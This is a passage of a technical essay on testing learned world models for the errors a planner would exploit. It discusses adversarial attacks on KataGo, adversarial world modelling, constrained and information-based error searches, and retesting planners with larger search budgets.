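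The adversary led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This extreme optimism differs from the errors in a learned world model because KataGo's search follows the exact rules of Go. It correctly predicts where the stones will be after each move but misjudges who is winning. An error search that compared predicted and real board positions after each of KataGo's moves would therefore find no errors.

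KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that further training against the improved program raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent. This training used 8 per cent as much compute as the defence.

Another defence trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. A new adversary then won 81 per cent of games against the defended program when it examined 512 positions per move. Training this adversary took less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the defended program. Using a different type of neural network in KataGo didn't help either.

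Most of the successful new attacks still relied on a ring of stones but varied its size, its position or the stones inside it. People found these variations easy to handle, but KataGo had learned to defend only against particular rings. Similarly, a world model retrained on the errors a search has found could learn to avoid those errors but still make others like them. If the search finds no further errors, the developer should repeat it with a newly trained adversary before concluding that the fault has gone.

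### Small changes to a world model's inputs

The error-seeking method in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* attacks the world model directly. Parthasarathy, Kalra, Agrawal and colleagues call it adversarial world modelling. For a recorded latent state z, action a and next latent state z′, the adversary looks for small changes δ that maximise

‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

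where f is the world model. Parthasarathy and colleagues generate the changes as follows.

1. Set a limit for each change, in proportion to how much the recorded states and actions vary.
2. Start from random changes within those limits.
3. Calculate whether raising or lowering each number would increase the error, and move it that way by 1.25 times its limit.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds its limit.
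5. Train the model to predict the original z′ from the altered state and action.

Replacing the single large step with two or three smaller ones took longer and did not consistently improve results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with DINO-WM in 50 trials per task.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, retrained on its own plans | Gradient planner, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
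|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training improved the gradient planner on all four tasks, while retraining on its own plans helped only on PointMaze. Adversarial training also improved a different model, LeWM, from 72 to 82 per cent on PushT and from 74 to 80 on Wall. Each task had only 50 trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

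The adversary can earn reward even where the model is right. Suppose a robot's next position always equals its current position plus the action, and a recording shows it moving from 0 to 1 with an action of 1. The adversary changes the action to 1.1. A perfect model now predicts 1.1, but the target is still the recorded position, 1, so the adversary earns reward for a difference of 0.1 that isn't a model error. Larger changes make the target more wrong. This may be why large changes to the latent state sometimes reduced planning success considerably in the tests by Parthasarathy and colleagues.

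The search also stays close to recorded data. If the robot has only recorded the corridor, small changes to those recordings will not lead to the bridge, so a tester can't use this method to find where the deployed planner would fail.

### When likelihood removes the wrong failures

Using the likelihood term assumes that a failure which ordinary disturbances rarely cause will also be rare once the system is in use. This is reasonable for wind and sensor noise, because nobody chooses them. Lee and colleagues' stress testing also handles the system's own choices correctly. It multiplies only the probabilities of the disturbances, so unusual behavior by ACAS X itself adds no penalty.

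The assumption fails when somebody deliberately causes the rare event. Ordinary Go players presumably seldom built the rings that defeated KataGo, since Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in the three years since KataGo's release. But their adversary created them in game after game. If a tester had modelled KataGo's opponent as an ordinary player, the likelihood term would have heavily penalized these games.

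A planner also chooses rare actions, because it selects whichever plan has the highest predicted return. This becomes a problem when the tester doesn't have the deployed planner and lets the search choose the robot's actions instead. The tester might then measure the likelihood of those actions by how often human operators drove the robot that way.

Suppose there are two kinds of failing plan. In the first, the robot turns round for no reason and clips a shelf, which operators do once in 1,000 trips. In the second, it takes a precise series of turns towards a gap that the model wrongly predicts is wide enough, which operators do once in a million trips. The likelihood term is higher for the first kind by log 1,000, or 6.9. But the model predicts a low return for the first and the highest return for the second, so the planner never chooses the first and always chooses the second if it finds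 it.

How often it finds the gap depends on how much it searches. If a planner compares N plans drawn independently from ordinary behaviour, the probability that at least one of them is of a kind with probability p is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most Np

With 9,000 plans, the planner finds the gap in about 0.9 per cent of its searches, so this failure is 9,000 times as common as it is under the operators. A tester could allow for this by ignoring differences in log-likelihood smaller than log N, which is 9.1 here. The difference of 6.9 would then no longer be a reason to prefer the shelf.

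This correction doesn't work for CEM, which refits its distribution after every round. If CEM keeps the best tenth of its candidates, one round can make a kind of plan up to ten times as common. In the ideal case, where each new distribution matches the surviving candidates exactly, ten rounds could turn a one-in-ten-billion kind of plan into the planner's usual choice. A gradient-based planner doesn't sample plans, so N has no meaning for it.

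Experiments by Tian and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. On Wall, a likelihood term based on the training data would have steered a search away from the oversized actions. On Cube, where the model mispredicted sequences of ordinary actions, a term that scored each action separately would have hindered the search little, but it would not have helped find those sequences.

Likelihood under recorded behaviour is a better guide if the deployed planner avoids unusual plans, as Jing and Boularias's does with its novelty penalty, because the tester and the planner then exclude many of the same plans. For a planner without such a penalty, the tester should keep the likelihood term for disturbances that nobody controls and drop it for the planner's own actions. The search then needs another way to exclude actions the planner would never choose, or it will again find plans that clip shelves.

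## Directing the search towards states the deployed planner would reach

If the objective of an error search takes the task into account, the search can leave out plans that the deployed planner would never choose. A tester can add the task reward to the reward for finding errors, limit the search to plans that do well on the task, seek information about particular predictions, run the deployed planner on sampled tasks, or pick training environments where the model is worst. Each method relies on some guess about deployment and misses some errors.

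### Adding the task reward and the error reward

The simplest method gives each plan the score

(1 − λ) × predicted return + λ × estimated error

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020), in *Ready Policy One*, trained policies with this kind of score inside an ensemble of world models. Their error term is the standard deviation of the models' predicted rewards, summed over the steps of the plan. A disagreement about the colour of a wall therefore earns nothing unless it changes a predicted reward. When they used disagreement about the next state instead, the agent earned less on all four of their simulated robots, for example 319 instead of 390 on half-cheetah.

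Before each round of data collection, the agent picks λ from several values up to 0.5. It favours values whose data exposed large model errors in earlier rounds. The table shows the median reward over ten seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Robot | Task reward, with random noise in the actions | Fixed λ of 0.5 | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 261 | 283 | 390 |
| Ant | 186 | 217 | 238 |
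| Swimmer | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Hopper | 487 | 570 | 620 |

Some of the gain in the last column came from the adaptive agent's stopping rule, which ended each round of data collection once new data resembled the old. With this rule and λ fixed at 0, the agent still scored 604 on hopper and 223 on ant. On hopper, it improved more slowly when the error term had more weight.

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), added disagreement, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the task reward that DreamerV3 predicts. They also discarded an imagined rollout if at least a quarter of its steps had unusually high disagreement for that distance into the future. In a simulated driving task, their agent earned a reward of 476 and covered 502 metres, while plain DreamerV3 earned 375 and covered 391 metres. The bonus and the filter each helped when used alone. The agent's crashes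 were more severe in total than plain DreamerV3's, but not per metre driven.

In the hall with five doors, λ = 0.5 gives the bridge a score of 0.46 and the storeroom 0.40, so the search finds the error that matters on its first trip. At λ = 0.6, it goes to the storeroom instead. The switch happens at about λ = 0.54, which a tester could not know beforehand. This value also depends on units, and doubling the numbers on the disagreement scale would move it to 0.37.

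Some plans are not chosen at any λ. Suppose the hall also has a lift with a predicted return of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.3. When λ is below 0.54, the bridge scores higher than the lift, and when λ is above 0.54, the storeroom does. The lift is a fairly good route and the models' predictions for it differ a fair amount, but adjusting λ will never make the search choose it.

### Searching for errors only among good plans

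A tester can instead set a minimum predicted return c and

maximise the estimated error, subject to predicted return ≥ c

With c = 0.5, only the corridor and the bridge remain of the original five doors. The models agree completely about the corridor, so a disagreement of just 0.02 about the bridge is enough to send the search to the bridge. Without the threshold, disagreement led the search to the bridge only on the fourth trip. If the hall also has the lift, the search tries the lift first and then the bridge.

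This is an illustration, because no published study seems to have searched for world-model errors in this way. The closest methods use the same constraint for a different purpose. *CIM* (2022) trains an agent to spread its visits across many states while keeping its task return above a threshold. The threshold starts low, so the agent can explore freely, and rises as the agent improves. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) also balances the intrinsic and task rewards through a constraint instead of a hand-picked weight.

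The cross-entropy method needs a small change to handle the threshold. It ranks candidates that clear the threshold above those that do not, then sorts the first group by estimated error and the second by predicted return. The search improves the predicted return until it reaches c and only then looks for errors. *CIM* uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the return that adjusts automatically to enforce the constraint. At any moment this amounts to a weighted sum, so in the hall it could alternate between the bridge and the storeroom without ever trying the lift.

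The predicted return of 0.9 for the bridge is wrong, but the method still works because the deployed planner relies on the same wrong number. The threshold also allows for planners that search harder with the same model and task, since their plans will have higher predicted returns and will clear it too. But if only one in a million sequences of turns has a predicted return that high, an error search with a small budget will probably miss it.

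The constraint permanently excludes the hatch, since its predicted return is only 0.1. It also doesn't help when the models agree exactly. If their disagreement about the bridge were zero, nothing would steer the search towards the bridge rather than the corridor.

### Information about the predictions that matter

A threshold on the return still lets the search collect reward for trivial disagreements along a good route. Researchers in active learning have studied a similar problem. When they choose an example x for people to label, they often pick the one whose label y would reveal most about the model's parameters θ:

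BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)]

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is the same quantity as the expected information gain that the MAX agent seeks. For a world model, x is a state and action, and y is the next state.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, show that BALD can be arbitrarily high for useless data. Suppose we want to predict a curve between 0 and 1, and our model assumes that only nearby points have similar heights. We measure the curve at the M points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M², which are far from that interval and from one another. In their example, each measurement yields about half a bit of information about the curve, so the total goes to infinity as M grows, while the information about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

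Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It measures how much the label of x would reduce uncertainty about the label y* of another input x*, averaged over a distribution of inputs that we care about:

EPIG(x) = E_x* { H[p(y* | x*)] − E_y H[p(y* | x*, x, y)] }

Suppose the robot's models are split evenly between two layouts of the storeroom, and 80 per cent of them predict that the bridge is open. Looking into the storeroom would yield 1 bit of information and trying the bridge would yield 0.72 bits, so BALD selects the storeroom. If the target distribution contains only bridge crossings, and the storeroom reveals nothing about the bridge, EPIG is 0 for the storeroom and 0.72 for the bridge. A notice in the hall about bridge closures would also score well on EPIG, even if the deployed robot never reads it, because it provides indirect evidence about the bridge.

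In one experiment, Bickford Smith and colleagues let each method choose 50 points to label from a pool of 100,000 points in a plane. Over 100 runs, BALD produced much less accurate classifiers than random choice, while EPIG did well. BALD also got worse as the pool grew. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) explain in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* that a larger pool contains more extreme points, and BALD scores tend to be highest far from the existing data. They trace the remedy to a 1992 paper by MacKay.

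Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested neural networks on images of handwritten digits. EPIG's advantage was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. It still performed well when, lacking better information about the task, they drew the target inputs from the pool. This is encouraging, but that pool contained the 1s and 7s, whereas a planner's recorded data may contain none of the states its search will lead it to.

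### Information about the best trajectory

For a planner, a natural target is the path it would take if it knew the true dynamics. Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose each observation for the information it would give about this path. Let τ be the best trajectory, which the agent does not know. The score of a state and action is

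H(s′ | s, a, data) − E_τ H(s′ | s, a, data, τ)

The formula measures how much less uncertain the next state would be if we knew the best trajectory. A large reduction means that we would also learn a lot about the best trajectory by observing the next state. Mehta and colleagues estimate this reduction with Gaussian processes, statistical models that represent many possible functions consistent with the data.

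1. Draw 15 plausible world models from the Gaussian process.
2. Run the planner in each one with the task reward, and record the trajectory.
3. For each candidate state and action, calculate how uncertain the next state is. Then add one of the trajectories to the data as if it were a real observation, and calculate the uncertainty again. Average the reduction over the 15 trajectories.
4. Observe the real outcome for the candidate with the largest average reduction, add it to the data and repeat.

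They compared this with a search that seeks uncertainty anywhere in the state space. On Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm task, their agent solved the task after 251 observations, and the general search never did. In the single run whose models they examined, their agent's model was much worse than the general search's on random states and actions, but much better on those the planner used. Testing only on random states would have made the general search's model look better, even though it was less useful for planning.

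This first version could jump to any state, which is possible only in some simulators. In *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022) removed the need to jump, so the agent has to travel to the states it wants to observe. Their method scores a whole plan by how much information its observations would give together. Nearby states reveal similar things, so adding up the information from each state counts some of it more than once. When the researchers scored plans that way, the agent needed more data on every task.

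The 2022 experiments come close to comparing the two objectives discussed here. The agents in the table used the same planner and type of model and differed only in the score they maximised. The table gives the median number of observations, over five seeds, that each agent needed to perform as well as a planner with the true dynamics.

| Task | Information about the best trajectory | Information about the whole model | Task reward |
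|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 |
| Cartpole | 131 | 161 | 201 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | more than 500 | more than 500 |
| Reacher | 251 | more than 1,000 | 751 |

Seeking information about the whole model worked better than seeking reward on the two simplest tasks, but worse on plasma pressure and Reacher. Seeking information about the best trajectory worked better than both on all five tasks. The models it learned again had the lowest error on the states the planner used, but not on random states. These tasks are small, with at most ten numbers describing the state. Gaussian processes scale poorly to larger problems, and planning in many sampled models is slow. In the 2021 version, choosing one observation on Reacher took four to seven minutes.

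In the hall, this method directs the search to the hatch. Suppose one model in ten predicts that the hatch is open, with a return of 0.95, and the others predict that it is locked. The average predicted return is then close to the 0.1 in the example. The best route leads over the bridge in nine models and through the hatch in the tenth, so trying the hatch would give about 0.47 bits of information about the best route. Exploring the storeroom would give none because no model's best route depends on it.

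The method misses the error at the bridge if all the models wrongly predict that the bridge is open. Finding the hatch is enough for a developer who retrains the model, but if the model is frozen, the planner would still send the robot to the bridge.

### Running the deployed planner on sampled tasks

A tester who has the planner but doesn't know its task can invent tasks. The tester draws K reward functions from some distribution, runs the deployed planner on each with its real search budget, and executes the plans. If dₖ is the state visitation of the planner's policy for task k, the search as a whole visits states and actions with frequency

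d_search(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ dₖ(s, a)

This method needs no estimate of the model's error. By optimising, the planner selects plans that the model overrates, and the real outcomes reveal the errors, including those that all the models share. The robot discovers that the bridge is closed the first time it tries to cross it to reach a sampled destination.

The formula also limits the coverage ratio. If the deployed task makes up a share p of the sampled tasks, its policy contributes at least p times its own visits to the search, so the coverage ratio is at most 1/p. With 50 equally likely destinations, the limit is 50, compared with 20,000 in the running example for the guarantee covering all possible rewards. Different tasks can also lead to the same error. If 1 per cent of tasks do, a sample of 300 tasks will miss the error about 5 per cent of the time.

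The bound is useless if p is zero. For example, the tester might vary only the destination, while the deployed reward also includes a bonus for speed. Once deployed, the planner might take corners so fast that the model mispredicts the robot's grip, an error that none of the tests would reveal. Completely random rewards would not systematically exclude speed, but hardly any of them would give the planner a reason to complete a long chain of steps, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and delivering a parcel. The method also misses the hatch, because no sampled task makes the planner try a door that its model predicts is locked.

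No published experiment appears to measure how many of a deployed planner's errors this method finds. A related approach keeps the task but samples one plausible model and plans as if it were true, which might send the robot through the hatch. In Mehta and colleagues' comparison, a version of this approach had not solved the pendulum task after 50,000 observations. But that version used a different kind of model and planner, so the result is weak evidence about sampling models, and weaker evidence about sampling tasks.

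### Choosing training environments by model error

The methods so far search within one environment. A developer who will deploy a planner in many environments, such as different buildings, also has to decide which ones to explore. Rigter and colleagues' *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* chooses environments based on the world model's estimated error in each, in order to limit the agent's largest regret in any environment. Regret is the best possible return minus the return the agent earns.

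We can connect error to regret with the inequality for pessimism and optimism. If the planner finds the best policy in its model, then for every task

regret ≤ 2 × max over policies of |predicted return − true return|

The environment where this maximum is largest has the weakest guarantee, so it makes sense to collect more data there. The algorithm sometimes picks an environment uniformly at random and otherwise picks environment i with a probability proportional to

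exp(errorᵢ / η)

where a smaller η concentrates the choice on environments with large errors. For example, if three buildings have estimated errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and η is 0.1, the probabilities are about 2, 5 and 94 per cent. In Rigter and colleagues' experiments, the resulting models produced more robust policies than models from uniformly chosen environments.

This method chooses which building the agent explores, but not where it goes inside. A Plan2Explore agent still heads for whatever its ensemble disagrees about, which in the hall is the storeroom. The method can also choose the wrong building when the models share a mistake. If they all wrongly predict that a building's bridge is open, the building's estimated error is low and the agent rarely goes there. The developer must also include environments like the deployed one in the list, or the worst case on the list may be milder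 than the worst case in deployment.

### When the guess is wrong

Critics can fairly object that these methods replace one unknown with another, because to find where the deployed planner fails, the tester first has to guess something about which states it will reach.

| Method | First error found in the original hall | What the tester has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with λ = 0.5 | Bridge | The task reward, and how much return an error is worth |
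| Threshold of 0.5 on the return | Bridge | The task reward, and the lowest predicted return the planner would accept |
| EPIG | Depends on the target | The states and actions the planner will reach |
| Information about the best trajectory | Hatch | The task reward, and a set of plausible models |
| Sampled tasks | Bridge, if a task leads there | The range of tasks, and the planner's search budget |
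| Environments chosen by error | Storeroom | The range of environments |

A guess about the search budget is especially likely to become wrong, because developers often increase the budget after testing. Suppose one plan in 100,000 exploits a model error and looks better than every other plan. A planner that draws 300 independent plans will find such a plan in 0.3 per cent of its searches, and one that draws 9,000 will find it in 8.6 per cent. With a million draws, it will almost always find one. A tester who ran 100 searches with the smallest budget would probably see nothing wrong.

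There is some evidence that the search can work with a rough approximation of the deployed planner. Mehta and colleagues weakened the planner that generates trajectories for the 2021 search, by reducing its rounds of search on Reacher and its planning horizon on cartpole, but kept the planner used for the final test at full strength. Final performance hardly changed, even though the weakened planners would have performed much worse in that test. The exception was Reacher with only one round of search, which amounts to random search. However, the experiment measured the return after retraining on two small tasks, so it does not show that a weak planner finds the rare errors that a strong one would exploit in a frozen model.

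A guarantee that covers every policy would answer the objection completely, but it needs far too many episodes for a robot with a camera.

### Retesting with larger searches

A more practical reply is to check whether the errors found so far are still the ones that matter as the planner gets stronger. The tester freezes the model, runs the deployed planner on a fixed set of tasks with its normal search budget, and records every error encountered. The tester then doubles the budget several times, rerunning the same tasks and counting the new errors each time. Each search still produces one plan to execute, so each round needs the same number of real trials and only the computing time grows.

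If new errors keep appearing, the list is incomplete and the tester should not rely on it for a stronger planner. If they stop appearing, the list may still be incomplete. When no new errors appear in 300 independent runs at one budget, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of such runs would produce one. This figure applies only to that budget and that range of tasks.

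If a planner draws its plans independently, the tester can also use small searches to learn about larger ones. A hundred searches of 9,000 plans each examine 900,000 plans in total, so they are as likely to draw a plan that exploits a given error as one search of 900,000. If the planner always executes such a plan when it finds one, the hundred tests are also as likely to expose the error as the single larger search.

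The calculation does not hold for the cross-entropy method, because its repeated refitting can reach plans that independent sampling would almost never draw. The tester therefore has to increase the number of rounds as well as the number of candidates. On Tian and colleagues' Wall task, success rose until round 11 but had fallen to half its peak by round 60, so a tester who stopped at round 11 would have concluded that more search helps.

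Changing the planner can also expose new errors at the same budget. A gradient-based planner follows small slopes in the model's predictions that a sampling planner may miss, so the tester should repeat the series for each kind of planner that might be deployed. The tester must also restart the series after every repair.

Retesting finds only errors that the planner encounters. If the model wrongly predicts that the hatch is locked, the planner will not send the robot there, however large the search. To find that error, the tester still needs a search that sometimes tries plans the deployed planner would reject.
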